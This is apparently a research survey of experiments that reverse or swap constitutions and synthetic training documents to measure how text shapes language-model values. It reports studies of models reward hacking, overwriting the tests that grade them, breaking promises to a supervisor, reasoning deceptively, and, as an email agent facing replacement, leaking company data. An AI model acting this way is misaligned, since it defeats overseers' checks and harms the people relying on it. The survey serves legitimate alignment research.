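When the documents came at the end of training, the misaligned rate rose by 29 percentage points in one arm and fell by 44 in the other, compared with 6 and 36 when they were spread throughout. The shifts are still uneven in log-odds, at 1.2 toward misalignment and 4.5 away from it. But the model could clearly move toward misalignment, and further than the first version of the experiment showed.

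Generalization was also uneven. On questions about situations that the synthetic documents didn't cover, documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% even when they appeared throughout training, while documents about badly behaved AIs that appeared throughout training left the rate at 40%. When the documents about badly behaved AIs appeared only at the end of training, the rate on these questions rose to 68%.

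The researchers then gave the four main models the same assistant training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs throughout its earlier training also chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. Someone who compared only the finished assistants might have concluded that training on documents about AI reduces misalignment whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. Tice and colleagues suggest instead that early exposure to bad behavior made that behavior easier for later training to target. When the documents about badly behaved AIs were introduced late, their harmful effect lasted through assistant training.

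The study ran each condition only once because pretraining is expensive, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The 36-point drop is much too large for that to be likely. The test is less realistic than one where the model has to act, since the model only chooses between two options.

### When a short text relies on what the model already knows

A constitution can have a large effect even when most of its meaning comes from pretraining. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues tested a general principle, to do what is best for humanity, that didn't explain what that would be. A pretrained model with no further tuning used the principle to label the answers, so its notion of what is good for humanity had to come from pretraining.

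The preference model trained on these labels recognized harmful answers better than one trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then used the same labels, along with human feedback on helpfulness, to train an assistant. In side-by-side comparisons, people found its answers almost as harmless as those of an assistant trained on ordinary constitutional principles. It also expressed much less interest in power or survival.

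Kundu and colleagues write that pretraining data presumably determines how a model interprets the general principle. The principle worked well in preference models with 175 billion parameters but not in those with 52 billion, which might mean that larger models know more about what benefits humanity. But performance with the specific principles showed a similar jump between those sizes, so larger models may just be better at learning subtle distinctions of any kind.

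Reversing such a principle could take very few words and still produce a huge difference between the arms. "Do what is worst for humanity" would draw on pretraining text about villains, just as the original draws on pretraining text about kindness. The principle's text would have caused the difference, but by selecting between two patterns the model had already learned. To test whether training on a text can teach a model something new, the experimenter needs principles that the model couldn't infer from what it learned in pretraining.

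### Four constitutions for one starting model

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, gave one starting model four competing constitutions. The study, from June 2026, swapped the texts and didn't reverse any of them. Each constitution had ten articles:

- The consequentialist one judges actions by their outcomes.
- The deontological one forbids certain acts, such as torture, whatever good they might do.
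- The virtue one, based on Aristotle, tells the assistant to act with honesty, justice and independent judgment.
- The subordinate one, based on Aristotle's account of natural slaves, tells the assistant to take its goals from humans and obey.

The first two are nearly opposites. With the labels removed, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rated each 10 out of 10 for its own theory and 0 or 1 for the other theory.

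The researchers started with a helpful-only version of Mistral 7B, which they had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. This model answered prompts, and a much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, criticized and rewrote its answers to the harmful prompts over three rounds, using one of the constitutions. They chose Hermes because it had little safety training that might interfere. They then trained the model in each arm on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half rewritten safety answers. All four arms used the same prompts.

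The researchers tested the models on 240 harmful requests and 360 statements about ethics. For each statement, they asked the model whether it would say such a thing. A Claude model then judged whether the answer agreed with the relevant view, disagreed with it or was unclear. For about half the statements, agreeing with the view meant rejecting the statement.

| Share of answers | Starting model | Consequentialist | Deontological | Virtue | Subordinate |
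|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 92% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 16% |
| Agree with deontology | 63% | 13% | 63% | 69% | 30% |
| Agree with utilitarianism | 61% | 82% | 16% | 59% | 25% |
| Agree with virtue ethics | 93% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 42% |
| Agree with deferring to authority | 57% | 43% | 53% | 45% | 33% |

Every constitution reduced harmful answers by at least 76 points, so most of the reduction didn't depend on which ethical theory the text contained. When a prompt asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation, for example, the rewritten answer was a refusal under all four, though the reasons differed. With the virtue constitution, harmful answers fell from 92% to 4%, which would have looked like a great success if the researchers had tested no other constitution. The trained model also agreed with 90% of the statements about virtue, but the training didn't cause this agreement, because the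 model had started at 93%.

The virtue arm's deference to authority also fell, from 57% to 45%, and the consequentialist arm's fell to 43%. Only the virtue constitution has an article telling the assistant to judge instructions before following them. The virtue arm's drop fits that article, but testing that arm alone would not have shown that a quite different text has the same effect.

The clearest content effect is on utilitarianism, where the consequentialist text raised agreement by 21 points and the deontological text lowered it by 45. Treating the two as a reversed pair gives a content effect of 33 points and a general training effect of −12. A ceiling doesn't explain why the drop was larger than the rise, since agreement started at 61%.

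The results look even more lopsided on deontology. The consequentialist text lowered agreement by 50 points, while the deontological text left it unchanged. But explicit disagreement in the deontological arm fell from 26% to 12%, and unclear answers rose from 11% to 25%, so measuring only agreement missed part of the text's effect. The starting model also had room to move toward deontology, since agreement rose to 96% and 94% in other deontological arms trained on safety examples from a single category, harassment and illegal acts respectively.

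Unclear answers matter even more in the subordinate arm. It explicitly disagreed with deferring to authority only 5% of the time, compared with 40% for the starting model. Its agreement also fell, to 33%, and most of its other answers were unclear. The drop in agreement alone would suggest that the constitution backfired, but Del Pinal and colleagues consider the low rate of disagreement much closer to what the constitution calls for. However, the arm disagreed with the other three views at most 2% of the time, so it may have just learned to hedge.

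To summarize each arm, the researchers calculated a score they call constitutional voice:

V = (change on the arm's own view) − (average change on the other three views)

The consequentialist arm scored 49 and the virtue arm about 0. The score is useful for detecting a selective change, but a positive value doesn't mean the model moved toward its constitution. The deontological arm's agreement with deontology didn't change, but it scored 20 because its agreement with the other views fell. The subordinate arm scored 17 because its agreement with deference fell less than its agreement with everything else.

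These results show that the texts gave the models different ways of talking about ethics, not just a general tendency to be good. It's less clear whether the models would make different decisions. The safety examples contained each theory's reasoning, so the models could have learned its vocabulary from them. The judge also seems to have taken the models' reasons into account. One consequentialist model agreed with a statement about perfecting one's character and explained that virtues lead to good outcomes, but the judge marked the answer as disagreeing with virtue ethics. Some of the drop from 93% to 72% may come from answers like that.

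### Whether pretraining favors some constitutions

Del Pinal and colleagues argue that the results of training on a constitution depend on how well the pretraining data represent the constitution's ethical view. They draw on the persona selection model, a hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and that later tuning selects and refines one of them. If the pretraining data include a great deal about a coherent ethical view, a few examples should be enough to bring out the whole character. If they don't, the model might behave as intended in familiar cases but unpredictably in new ones.

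To test how well each view carried over to other kinds of harm, the researchers used the arms trained on only one category. The arms trained on harassment gave harmful answers to between 32% and 44% of requests about chemical and biological threats, compared with 98% for the starting model, even though the researchers had removed that subject from the safety examples. The virtue arm was safest after training on the full range of harms, but the consequentialist arm was safest after training on harassment alone, with 18.5% harmful answers overall against 22.0% for virtue.

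This is evidence that a constitution's performance on familiar cases doesn't fully predict its performance elsewhere, but only weak evidence that pretraining is the reason. The virtue arm was again the safest after training on illegal acts, so the order depends on the choice of examples as well as on the ethical view. The subordinate arm was always the least safe, but a constitution that requires an assistant to obey its users could have that effect however well pretraining covers that view. The study also didn't measure how much text about each view was in Mistral's pretraining data. A stronger test would add different amounts of text about each view to pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did with stories about AI, and then train the resulting models on the same four constitutions.

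### Choosing the behavior and the starting model

Before writing any principles, the experimenter should measure how often the starting model already shows the behavior on the kind of questions used in the final test. The wording and order of the options can affect the rate. Tice and colleagues averaged over eight versions of each question, using four formats with two answer orders each. A starting rate somewhere between 30% and 70% leaves room for the rate to rise or fall. If the experimenter picks questions because the starting model scored near 50% on them, some will have scored that way by chance, so the baseline should come from a fresh set of answers to the chosen questions.

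An experimenter can avoid most of the problem by testing preferences that the starting model lacks, such as a taste for particular cheeses. For questions closer to safety, the experimenter can look for two values that the starting model ranks about equally and reverse their priority in the written principles.

Another option is to start from a model with fewer habits. The helpful-only Mistral's rate of harmful answers could fall by 92 points, whereas gpt-oss-20b's rate on plainly stated harmful requests could not fall at all. But removing one habit doesn't remove the others, and Mistral still showed 93% agreement with virtue ethics. The researchers had made it helpful by training it on Alpaca, which shifted opinions on immigration in experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from Alpaca and not from pretraining. The researchers could have distinguished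 the two by measuring the base model's agreement before instruction tuning.

A base model has no assistant habits from tuning, but it may not answer questions reliably. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so their base models would know the format. A result from a base model also may not apply to a finished assistant, which is usually what a developer cares about. Running the same pair of texts on both kinds of model would show how much the assistant's habits change the content effect.

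Using models from different families also helps, because the same training can affect them very differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that training on insecure code had relatively little effect on Qwen 2.5 models in the original experiments on emergent misalignment. A reversed text that fails to change one model's behavior might still change another's.

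## Experiments that reverse or swap training documents

When a developer reverses a constitution and generates new answers from it, the text and the examples both change. Training on synthetic documents lets the developer change only the text, because an article about how an assistant behaves usually contains no sample answers to copy. If the developer trains two copies of a model on opposite articles and the copies then behave differently, imitation of sample answers is a less likely explanation.

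Three teams have run experiments that reverse or swap training documents, though none reversed a constitution. A team at Anthropic reversed a description of how Claude behaves. A team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, swapped the preferences of two parties that a model might try to please. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows program kept a set of preferences fixed and swapped the reason for them.

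### Documents about a Claude that cheats

A model reward hacks when it earns reward by breaking the intent of a task, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether a model could pick up this habit from reading about it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one about a Claude that never reward hacks and one about a Claude that does so whenever it can. The documents discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. Each set started from a list of facts, and four of the facts came in opposed pairs:

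| Documents against reward hacking | Documents for reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Claude puts the user's intent first | Claude puts its reward first |
| Claude never reward hacks | Claude always reward hacks when it can |
| Anthropic's training environments are secure | Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit |
| Serving the user's intent earns reward most efficiently | Reward hacking earns reward most efficiently |

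"Never" and "always" can both be false of a model, and most models presumably start somewhere between them. The pair about training environments is unrelated to Claude's character. A model that learned only that its environments are easy to exploit might look for exploits more often without acquiring a new aim. The experiment can't distinguish that from a change in how the model sees itself.

The two sets of documents weren't exact opposites either. The reward hacking set drew on three additional facts, which linked thinking about reward to hacking, and it totaled 149.9 million tokens, compared with 92.3 million for the other set. Hu and colleagues tested their models partway through training and found that most of the change came in roughly the first 59 million tokens, so the extra volume probably mattered little. The extra facts might still have mattered, because documents about them were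 presumably in the early batches too.

The researchers trained several sizes of pretrained model, plus the base model of Haiku, a small Claude model. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to hack. In one task, writing a persuasive phone review, the hack was to exaggerate the phone's features and play down reported problems. The researchers included sample transcripts of good behavior in the prompt and told the models that nobody would see their scratchpads. A classifier checked the answers for hacking and the scratchpads for reasoning about how to maximize reward.

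| Model and measure | Starting model | Documents for hacking | Documents against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reward hacking moved in the expected direction in both arms of both models. For XL, the content effect was 2.8 points. The increase was larger than the decrease, partly because a rate of 4.7% can't fall very far. The increase was also larger in log-odds (0.71 versus 0.31), so the low starting rate doesn't fully explain the difference, and the three extra facts may also contribute. The smaller models were less consistent. Documents for hacking didn't raise the rate in L, and documents against it didn't lower the rate in S, which often gave answers that had little to do with the task.

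Reasoning about reward rose in both arms. In XL, the content effect on this measure was about 2.6 points, while the average of the two arms was about 4.3 points above the starting model. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some documents against hacking discussed how to maximize reward, to explain that serving the user is the best way to do it. So a model trained on many documents about reward may reason about it more, even if the documents recommend ignoring it.

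The experiment had no neutral arm. The researchers point out that both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so neither vocabulary nor the short document format can easily explain the gap between the arms. But they could still explain part of the difference between either arm and the starting model. Training on the documents also made the models worse at writing correct Python functions, and a neutral arm would have shown whether this general decline affected the hacking rate.

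The researchers next gave the Haiku models reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. The documents' effects carried over to new tasks. Documents for hacking made the models more likely to agree with a user's politics, and documents against it made them less likely to. On coding problems where the model could overwrite the test that graded it, the model trained on documents for hacking tried to do so 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the baseline and 0.01% for the model trained on documents against it. The error bars cover only about one standard error, so the smallest of these differences deserve little weight.

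More realistic assistant training removed the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to about zero, and the increase in deception disappeared in all but one version of the training, where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% compared with 0.1%. Some milder effects persisted. Models trained on documents against hacking still hacked less after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, but not after supervised training on example conversations. Hu and colleagues tested these two methods separately and expect a real pipeline, which uses both, to remove more of the effects.

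But an effect that seems to have disappeared can come back. After supervised training for helpfulness alone, the models rarely reasoned about reward, whichever documents they had been trained on. The researchers then put them in an environment that rewarded hacks as well as honest solutions. All of them hacked more, but those trained on documents that favored hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others. An experimenter who tested the models only after the helpfulness training would have missed this difference.

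*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used documents to try to change how a model interprets reward hacking, rather than how often the model does it. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, on the grounds that it helps developers find and fix flaws in their environments. The training did not protect the model from the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to reward hack. Documents may be able to change the rate of a behavior without changing what the model associates with it.

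### Exchanging what two parties prefer

The two sets of documents about Claude differed in length and in the number of facts. One way to avoid such differences is to include the same two parties and two options in every set and swap only which party prefers which option. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this design to measure reward-seeking, defined as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's output. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to help users, so the researchers had to make the grader's preferences conflict with the users'.

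Changing a single belief isn't enough to show why a model's behavior changed. If a model reads that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) over step-by-step for-loops, and it starts using comprehensions, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. The researchers ran into this problem in early trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model switched to comprehensions because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, although no document had mentioned the leadership's views.

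They therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader preferred comprehensions and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred loops. The other copy read the exact opposite. A shorter account by the same researchers, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_not-f) − rate_f(G_not-f, D_f)

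Here f is a feature such as using comprehensions, and not-f is the alternative. G is the grader and D is the other authority. The first term is how often a model uses f when it has read that the grader wants f and the other authority wants not-f. The second term is how often it uses f when it has read the reverse.

A model's prior liking for comprehensions cancels out of this formula. Let b be the rate at which the model would use comprehensions if neither authority influenced it. This includes its old habits and any general effect of reading so much about comprehensions. Let g be the number of points by which the grader's preference shifts the rate toward what the grader wants, and let d be the same for the other authority. If the effects add, then:

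rate_f(G_f, D_not-f) = b + g − d

rate_f(G_not-f, D_f) = b − g + d

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels b and leaves 2(g − d). For example, let g be 20 and d be 5. A model that would otherwise use comprehensions 70% of the time ends up at 85% in one copy and 55% in the other, while one that would otherwise use them 30% of the time ends up at 45% and 15%. The gap is 30 points in both cases. Anyone comparing it with a content effect needs to halve it first. A gap of zero means the two authorities have equal influence, which could be because neither has any.

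The cancellation fails near 0% and 100%, so the researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds. The cancellation also doesn't remove differences between the documents about each authority. If the documents about the grader are more believable, g will be larger for that reason alone. The researchers gave each authority 4,600 documents and about 10.2 million tokens per preference, and the documents described what the authorities wanted without showing models acting on it. But equal token counts don't make the documents equally believable, so a change in the gap between two models trained on the same documents is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

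A prior leaning toward one of the authorities doesn't cancel either, because the gap measures that leaning. To test the method, the researchers trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favored the right authority every time. The original model had leaned toward the grader on these tasks and on three other tests. Training it to please users moved it toward users on all four, but it still leaned slightly toward the grader on the other three. The method also worked on a model that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained to reward hack. That model's average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

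The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that made OpenAI's reasoning model o3 more capable, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the first checkpoint and the last, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less.

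The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the gap between the grader and users probably shrank when a coding task came with an ethical dilemma. The researchers trained only one copy of the model per setting, so their error estimates leave out the variation between training runs. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within a reassuringly narrow range of 82% to 86%. But any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

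Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' content more often in their reasoning, so the gap might have grown because they recalled that content better. To check this, the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, although on ten of the tests at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's answers met this criterion.

The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model needed a file-editing tool to finish the task, but to get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

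| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Either arm would have been misleading by itself. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before training on any documents, so someone who trained only that arm would have concluded that beliefs about the grader hardly mattered. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, and the researchers suspect this was simply because both made honesty more salient. Someone who looked only at the first column might have concluded that a model keeps its promises more often when it believes the grader rewards breaking them.

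This experiment tests which authority's stated preference the model follows. It doesn't test whether a constitution works, because the documents didn't give the model principles to follow. A model could follow its constitution closely and still have a large grader gap on quotation marks, which no constitution is likely to mention. The researchers note that they didn't test every authority, and that OpenAI's Model Spec might have more influence than the grader. It would be useful to test this by training one copy of the model on documents in which the Model Spec asks for f and the grader rewards not-f, and another copy on documents with the two reversed. That would at least show whether the content of a spec outweighs the model's expectations about reward.

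### The same cheeses for different reasons

The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to how developers use a constitution, because the model trains on documents about a spec before it trains on demonstrations. They published this method, which they call model spec midtraining, in May 2026. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by pro-America values. Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. A preference for cream cheese over Brie, for example, fits a taste for cheap things, a taste for American things, or just a taste for cream cheese.

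On subjects that the conversations didn't cover, each model favored the value from its own documents. Li and colleagues trained each model with four random seeds, so the result is unlikely to come from a single lucky run.

This design isolates the text better than a reversal that also changes the demonstrations. If an experimenter reverses a brevity rule and generates new answers to match, one arm trains on short answers and the other on long ones. The model in the second arm would write longer answers even without training on the rule. In the cheese experiment, both arms trained on identical conversations, so the conversations alone can't explain why the arms differed.

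Li and colleagues also tested whether the documents would have the same effect without the cheese conversations, by training models on only the documents and general instructions. These models showed the intended values on new subjects less often than the models trained on both the documents and the conversations. This suggests that the documents changed what the models learned from the conversations, and didn't only make them like cheap or American things.

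The result has been hard to reproduce consistently. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, with one seed each, and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. The table shows how much more effect the documents had with the cheese conversations than without them, calculated with their formula, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-America values |
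|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 (−0.08 to 0.00) | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) |
| Gemma | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) |
| OLMo | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Qwen | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.02) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| Nemo | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.26) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |
| Granite | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |

Only Granite shows a clear effect for both sets of documents. Nemo has the largest effect for affordability and none for pro-America values, while Llama has the opposite pattern. For OLMo, Qwen and Nemo, the models trained on the pro-America documents expressed more pro-America views without the cheese conversations than with them, so the documents seem to have had much of their effect directly. OLMo's value in the table is still positive because the cheese conversations lowered pro-America views even more in the model that wasn't trained on the documents.

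### What a true reversal would add

The two arms in the cheese experiment shifted on different questions, because liking cheap things and liking American things aren't opposites. The experiment doesn't show whether documents can push a model in either direction on the same question. If Llama already preferred affordable things, for example, the documents might only have strengthened that preference, and documents favoring expensive things might have had no effect.

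Reversing the reason is difficult with real cheeses. Cream cheese is cheap, so documents in which the assistant likes it for being expensive would be implausible. An experimenter could use invented cheeses instead. In one set of documents, the assistant's favorite cheeses would be the cheapest ones and it would like them for that reason, while in the other set the same cheeses would be the most expensive and it would like them for that. Both models would train on the same conversations, which wouldn't mention price. The experimenter would then ask both models to choose between cheap and expensive paintings, bicycles and coats. Because both models' choices fall on the same scale from cheap to expensive, a prior liking for cheap things would cancel when the models are compared, as it does in the grader gap.

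The invented trading world that Baines and colleagues built has some of these advantages. Following the charter and maximizing profit aren't opposites, but the test cases forced a choice between them, so both arms can be measured on the same scale. The two sets of documents were also unusually well matched. A language model that hadn't seen either rule planned the title, audience and summary of each document, and another model wrote two versions of it, one for each rule. Each set contained about 47.5 million tokens. The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew after training on identical demonstrations. The results are for the largest amount of matched documents used with each model.

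| Model | Profit documents | Unrelated text | Charter documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 22% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 43% | 75% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5% | 37% | 90% |

The middle column shows how much each set of documents contributed. For GLM-4.5-Air, the charter documents raised the rate by 53 points and the profit documents lowered it by 32, but the two sets were about equally strong in log-odds, with shifts of 2.7 and 2.4. For Gemma 3 12B, the log-odds shifts were 1.9 and 0.7, so the charter documents had more effect even after allowing for the rate's floor of zero. The smallest model hardly responded to either set, so an experimenter who tested only that model might have concluded that documents don't matter.

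The middle column comes from training on ordinary text, as in the constitutional midtraining experiment on Nemotron. It therefore doesn't control for the style of the synthetic documents. Most of these results also come from a single training run.

### Reversing the demonstrations instead

Researchers can also keep the documents fixed and reverse the demonstrations, which shows how much of an ordinary reversal's effect might come from the demonstrations. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They tested models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can take a harmful action, such as leaking company data. In Qwen2.5-32B, training on documents about the spec and then on demonstrations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%. Training on demonstrations alone reduced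 it only to 48%, even when they included written reasoning.

Baines and colleagues repeated this but replaced some of the demonstrations with reversed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers meant to violate the spec, and a judge discarded any that didn't. With no reversed demonstrations, the harmful rate in Qwen2.5-32B was 6% with the documents and 44% without them. With 2% reversed demonstrations, the rates were 31% and 65%. The documents lowered the rate by a similar amount in both cases (38 and 34 points), so they didn't make the model more resistant to reversed demonstrations. With 20% reversed demonstrations, the model trained on the documents returned to 67%, its harmful rate before any of this training.

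If so few examples can have such a large effect, then when a reversal changes both the text and all the examples, much of the result will probably come from the examples. Examples can also make up for missing text. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. In Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with written reasoning eventually did about as well without the documents as with them, but by then both rates were near zero, so the test could no longer show a difference.

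### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues compared bare rules, rules with added reasons, and rules with an equal length of added subrules. Their comparison bears on a disagreement among developers. Some favor explicit rules, because values can seem too vague to constrain a model in new situations. Others favor explaining the values behind the rules, because explaining a rule's purpose can help a model apply it to cases the rule doesn't mention.

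Adding subrules and adding reasons both reduced harmful actions in the email-agent tests, over four seeds. Qwen2.5-32B also reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harm less often with reasons than with subrules. The order was the same in Qwen3-32B, which did this at a rate of 6% with bare rules, 2% with subrules and 0% with reasons, but those rates are too low to show much about the size of the difference.

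All three specs ask for the same behavior, so this experiment tests added text rather than a reversal. Because the lengths are matched, it is fairly good evidence that reasons have an effect that subrules don't. It doesn't show that the particular reasons matter. Li and colleagues wrote sensible reasons for sensible rules, and a model might become more careful after reading any thoughtful discussion of why rules deserve respect. An arm with the same rules and equally long but irrelevant reasons would test this, and Khursheed and colleagues' comparison of two justifications is a step toward such a test.

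## Experiments with opposed characters and opposed rewards

Reversing the principles in a generator's prompt also changes the training answers. The experiment can still show whether the two versions shift a behavior in opposite directions and how much other behavior changes. Other researchers have given a model principles that conflict with its reward to see which one its behavior follows.

### Traits trained up and down

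Psychologists often describe personality using five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In 2026, a group of researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to have more or less of each one. They wrote two short constitutions per trait. One described the model as high in the trait, not low, and the other as low, not high. Both described it as unchanged on the other four traits. The researchers put each constitution through a modified version of Maiya and colleagues' pipeline, which gave them ten adapters. As a control, they trained one more adapter on a constitution that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits.

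This is a true reversal for every trait. Each of the ten adapters moved its own trait in the intended direction, both in the model's writing and in its answers to a personality questionnaire. Each also moved some of the other traits, but by less.

In the original pipeline, only the preferred answers come from a teacher model, so the student probably learns the teacher's style along with the trait. The researchers instead had the teacher write both the preferred and the rejected answers. They found that this reduced the overlap between traits and made the two adapters for each trait closer to opposite. Anyone who builds a reversal from pairs of answers could do the same.

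Some of the side effects seem to come from training in general. The researchers also searched for traits that might describe language models better than the five used for humans, and trained a pair of adapters on one of them, initiative. The high-initiative adapter worked, while the low-initiative one was weaker and less selective. Both made the model less cautious about what it claimed to know. Since the two constitutions recommended opposite behavior, this loss of caution probably didn't come from the content of either one.

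Other side effects may come from how the researchers defined a trait. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with harmful requests more often, even though their definition of agreeableness included compliance. But the definition also included altruism, and the reversal was meant to lower both. Reversing a broad trait reverses everything included in it, so researchers may not be able to tell which part changed the behavior.

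### Flipping an adapter instead of training the opposite

Instead of training a second adapter for the opposite character, an experimenter can flip the first one by multiplying it by −1. This worked fairly well in the personality experiments, where flipping an adapter trained to raise a trait lowered it, and vice versa. Gemma 3 27B tends to become frustrated when it can't solve a puzzle, and the flipped adapter for high neuroticism affected this about as much as the adapter trained for low neuroticism. Flipping the handbook adapter described earlier didn't reverse its effect on refusals, perhaps because that effect was a byproduct of training and not something the handbook included.

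However, flipping an adapter also flips the general training effect. Take G and C as before, and assume that a flipped adapter has exactly the opposite effect. The shifts from the starting model are then:

Trained upward: G + C

Trained downward: G − C

Trained upward, then flipped: −G − C

The last two differ by 2G, so one can stand in for the other only when G is small, which it isn't for some behaviors. The researchers measured how often Llama apologized after a user wrongly objected to its answer. The control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did, so the pipeline may have caused most of the change in the agreeable model. Flipping the agreeableness adapter would then mostly reverse the pipeline's effect. But the control isn't perfectly neutral. The researchers point out that telling a model not to vary on any trait could itself change how it answers.

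They also looked for the pipeline's general effect in the weights. One pattern distinguished all ten adapters from the starting model, as such an effect might. But when they adjusted the adapters along this pattern, hoping to improve them, the adapters stopped producing their traits, so the pattern doesn't seem to isolate the general effect.

### Scoring every model on every constitution

*Side Effects of Character Training* looked for side effects more widely by scoring 11 of Maiya and colleagues' character-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on all 11 constitutions. Of the 121 scores, 11 are on-target, meaning they compare a model with its own constitution. The other 110 are off-target.

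The off-target scores show how specific a text's effect is. If a model trained on humor gains as much on remorse and mathematics as on humor, the judges probably prefer its answers regardless of trait. If it gains only on humor and sarcasm, the humor and sarcasm texts may overlap, or the starting model may associate the two traits.

The scores come from a method called EigenBench:

1. The experimenter picks a moral dilemma and three models at random. Two of the models answer the dilemma without seeing any constitution.
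2. The third model acts as judge. It reads the constitution, comments on each answer without knowing who wrote it, and picks the one that fits better or calls a tie.
3. After many rounds, a statistical model estimates how much each judge favors each of the other models.
4. The method combines these estimates into one score per model, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves.

If t is a model's share of the total score and N is the number of models, its rating is

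1500 + 400 log₁₀(N × t)

The average on-target gain over the starting model was 156 points, which on this scale means a share about 2.5 times as large. Character training therefore usually worked as intended. Sycophancy gained the most, at 241 points, and goodness the least, at 15.

Training on the goodness constitution raised the model's goodness score by only 15 points, but training on any of the other ten constitutions lowered it below the starting model's score, even when the character was a loving one. The study's explanation is that earlier tuning had already made Qwen about as good as it could easily get, so almost any further training would make it worse. If so, the goodness text was offsetting a negative general training effect, and its content effect was larger than 15 points.

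The most surprising off-target result is that the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained on that constitution. The misaligned model also gained 52 points on sarcasm. I would not rely on the order of the two models on the misalignment constitution, because EigenBench gives the most weight to the highest-scoring judges, which here are the most misaligned ones. The study acknowledges that such models may be bad judges of anything. Still, training on sarcasm seems to have changed more than the model's tone. In the experiments with harmful advice, the sarcastic character had also given many misaligned answers on Llama, but not on Qwen.

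The study repeated the whole grid with untrained models that had the constitutions in their prompts. The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared, because the judges now saw the sarcasm as an obvious performance. Training on the mathematical constitution had raised the model's score on that text by 223 points, but putting the constitution in the prompt lowered the score by 26. With the misalignment constitution in its prompt, the model scored higher on goodness than with no prompt, because it often refused to play the part. If a generator reacted this way to a reversed text, its training data would push the reversed arm toward the original principles.

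The study also tested prompts that conflicted with training, by giving each of three trained models (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) each of the three constitutions as a prompt. The loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad behavior, but the misaligned prompt had little effect on the loving model. The study attributes this asymmetry to pretraining or earlier tuning. If that's right, the loving prompt matched habits the starting model already had.

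### Rewards that conflict with a prompt

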